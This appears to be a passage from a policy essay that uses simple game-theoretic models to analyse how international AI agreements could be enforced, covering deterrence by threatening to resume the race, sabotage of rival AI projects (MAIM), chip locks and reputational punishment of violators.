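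A simple example shows how the risk of catastrophe can deter a state from defecting first. Each side values the present balance at 100, winning at 150, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. If defecting carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 75 per cent chance of winning if none occurs, it is worth about 91, so the state complies. If the risk were 5 per cent, defecting would be worth about 102, and the state would defect. If the other side reacted so slowly that the defector's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, the risk would have to exceed about 17.5 per cent to deter it.

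The threat to race after a breach is credible between equals, but carrying it out harms the enforcer. Once the enforcer discovers that its rival has defected, racing from behind with a 25 per cent chance of winning is worth about 24 to it. Staying out has a negative value, because the rival would win or cause a disaster. The enforcer therefore races and ends up 76 worse off than before the breach. Racing also brings back the danger that led it to sign the agreement.

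The threat makes no sense against a small state. If the enforcer resumed its own programme in response to a middle power's illegal model, the other superpower would probably do the same. With even chances of winning and the same 10 per cent risk, the resulting race would be worth about 58 to the enforcer, compared with 100 for carrying on as before. A smaller response, such as closing one site to the violator's inspectors, would be more credible but would deter less.

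The United States is ahead, so China would have a lot to fear from a US threat to resume the race. The same threat from China would worry Washington less, except to the extent that Washington feared a catastrophe.

Chip locks can hinder this kind of enforcement. Aarne and Petrie point out that if an agreement relies only on verification, each side can start racing as soon as it catches the other breaking the rules. If locks enforce the rules, a violator that has secretly prepared a way around them can move at once, while its rival must first work out how to unlock its own chips. They conclude that an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable, unless a short breach could be decisive. In 2025 they thought a violator would have to finish within hours to beat near-instant verification, which they did not find plausible.

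Fearon argues that the more parties expect to gain or lose from each other in future, the easier it is to enforce a bargain through the threat of retaliation. But they will also live with its terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. Designing an AI agreement to last for decades might therefore make it easier to enforce but harder to sign.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

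Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would disrupt the project, perhaps starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to missile strikes on data centres. A rival that expected this would gain little by starting such a project.

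The saboteur acts to protect itself, so its threat rests on its direct stake in the outcome. The same is true of threats against any breach that might be decisive. MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to act in much the same way. It imagines them telling other governments to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, even at the risk of military retaliation.

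Sabotage deters only if it is likely to work, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability depend on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects. If a state has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rival's project in time and a 70 per cent chance of then stopping it, the project still has a 44 per cent chance of succeeding, far above the 17 per cent at which the violator in the earlier example would go ahead. Raising the two chances to 95 and 90 per cent would cut the project's chance of success to about 15 per cent.

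A rival might try to protect its data centres by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to fail, because a hardened site would be slow to build and other states could attack it before it was finished. This argument is weaker for small sites, which are easier to hide.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections. The threat deters only if the people who matter already believe in it, and in a large government somebody may not have heard of it or may not take it seriously. Its deterrent effect is probably temporary, because better chips and methods will make dangerous projects smaller. The threat could also lead to war, although they accept that an open race could too. A long standoff might make AI itself more dangerous, because each side would want systems that strongly favoured it and could police its rivals.

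Hendrycks and colleagues reply to the charge of recklessness that they are not advocating attacks. They argue that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage threatening AI projects, and that it is better to make the resulting standoff stable than to leave it to chance. They want governments to publicize their readiness to act, agree on inspections, and perhaps share control of off-switches. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that someone will not know about the threat, but it doesn't address projects shrinking, which would make both spying and sabotage harder.

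A treaty could make sabotage less dangerous for the state that carries it out. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties promise not to retaliate. A superpower that had just broken the agreement's main rule might not keep that promise, but a third country would have a legal reason to stay out of the dispute.

### Where an example still pays

Making an example of a violator is still worthwhile when breaches are small and frequent. With thirty parties, the draft agreement's 90-day updates to the chip register would mean about 120 filings a year. Suppose one party files three months late, and the enforcer loses 1 unit by withholding a shipment of chips in response. The enforcer has no direct stake in the breach, and each later lapse would do only 0.5 units of damage. If the penalty made each later filing 5 percentage points less likely to be late, it would prevent enough damage to make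 up for the enforcer's loss after 40 filings, or about four months. This calculation treats each late filing as a separate decision, which would be wrong for a run of false filings that hides one cluster. The other parties would learn only that the enforcer will accept small losses, but that is enough for them to expect a penalty for filing late.

The case is less clear when the enforcer expects many more states to become able to break the agreement. Suppose a middle power trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, when no other state is ready to copy it. The enforcer would lose 10 by punishing the violation, and its direct stake is 2. Thirty more states will be able to do the same in a few years, and the example would be worth 1 for each state that still remembered it and thought it relevant. If the enforcer's reputation again has a one in four chance of lapsing each year,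 and the thirty states gain this ability after three years, the example is worth 12.7, so punishing is worthwhile. If they gain it after five years, the example is worth 7.1. Adding the direct stake gives 9.1, slightly less than the enforcer would lose by punishing.

States watching from other treaties can make up for a shortage of possible violators, but only if their situation is similar. Suppose a trading hub lets 5,000 restricted chips through to an unregistered site. The American officials who would penalise it also police exports of weapons parts and machine tools, and thirty other governments deal with them. Suppose also that punishing the hub would make each of those governments 3 percentage points less likely to allow a breach, and that preventing a breach is worth 10 units to the United States. The example would then gain it 9 units in addition to its direct stake of 2, enough to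 justify the penalty even if it lost 10 by imposing it. Governments in an unrelated environmental treaty would learn almost nothing from the example. Even if 190 of them each became a tenth of a percentage point less likely to commit a breach of the same size, the gain would be only 1.9. This fits the research Sartori summarises, in which past conduct matters mostly in linked disputes.

If Washington and Beijing punished the hub together, other states would learn that the two could cooperate against a third state, but much less about what either would do alone or how each would treat the other.

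Making an example is most informative when other states doubt that the enforcer cares about the limit. Suppose that a year after signing, an American ally trains a model slightly above the limit, which endangers nobody. Other governments think there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington would enforce the limit against anyone, and an 80 per cent chance that it wants the limit only as a way to hurt its adversaries. Punishing an adversary would leave those figures unchanged, since both kinds of government would do it. But suppose the first kind would always punish an ally, and the second kind would do so only one time in ten. If Washington punishes its ally, the estimated chance that it is serious rises from 20 to 71 per cent.

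An enforcer whose reputation with other states is already settled, good or bad, gains much less from a single dramatic case. An initial estimate of 1 per cent would rise only to 9 per cent, and one of 95 per cent would rise to just over 99 per cent.

The enforcer also needn't take the largest possible loss to show that it is serious. If a government that didn't care about the limit would accept a loss of at most 3 to be thought serious, a penalty that loses the enforcer 4 is about as convincing as one that loses it 10. The penalty must still hurt the violator by more than the breach was worth to it, or the next state will conclude that Washington is serious and violate the limit anyway.
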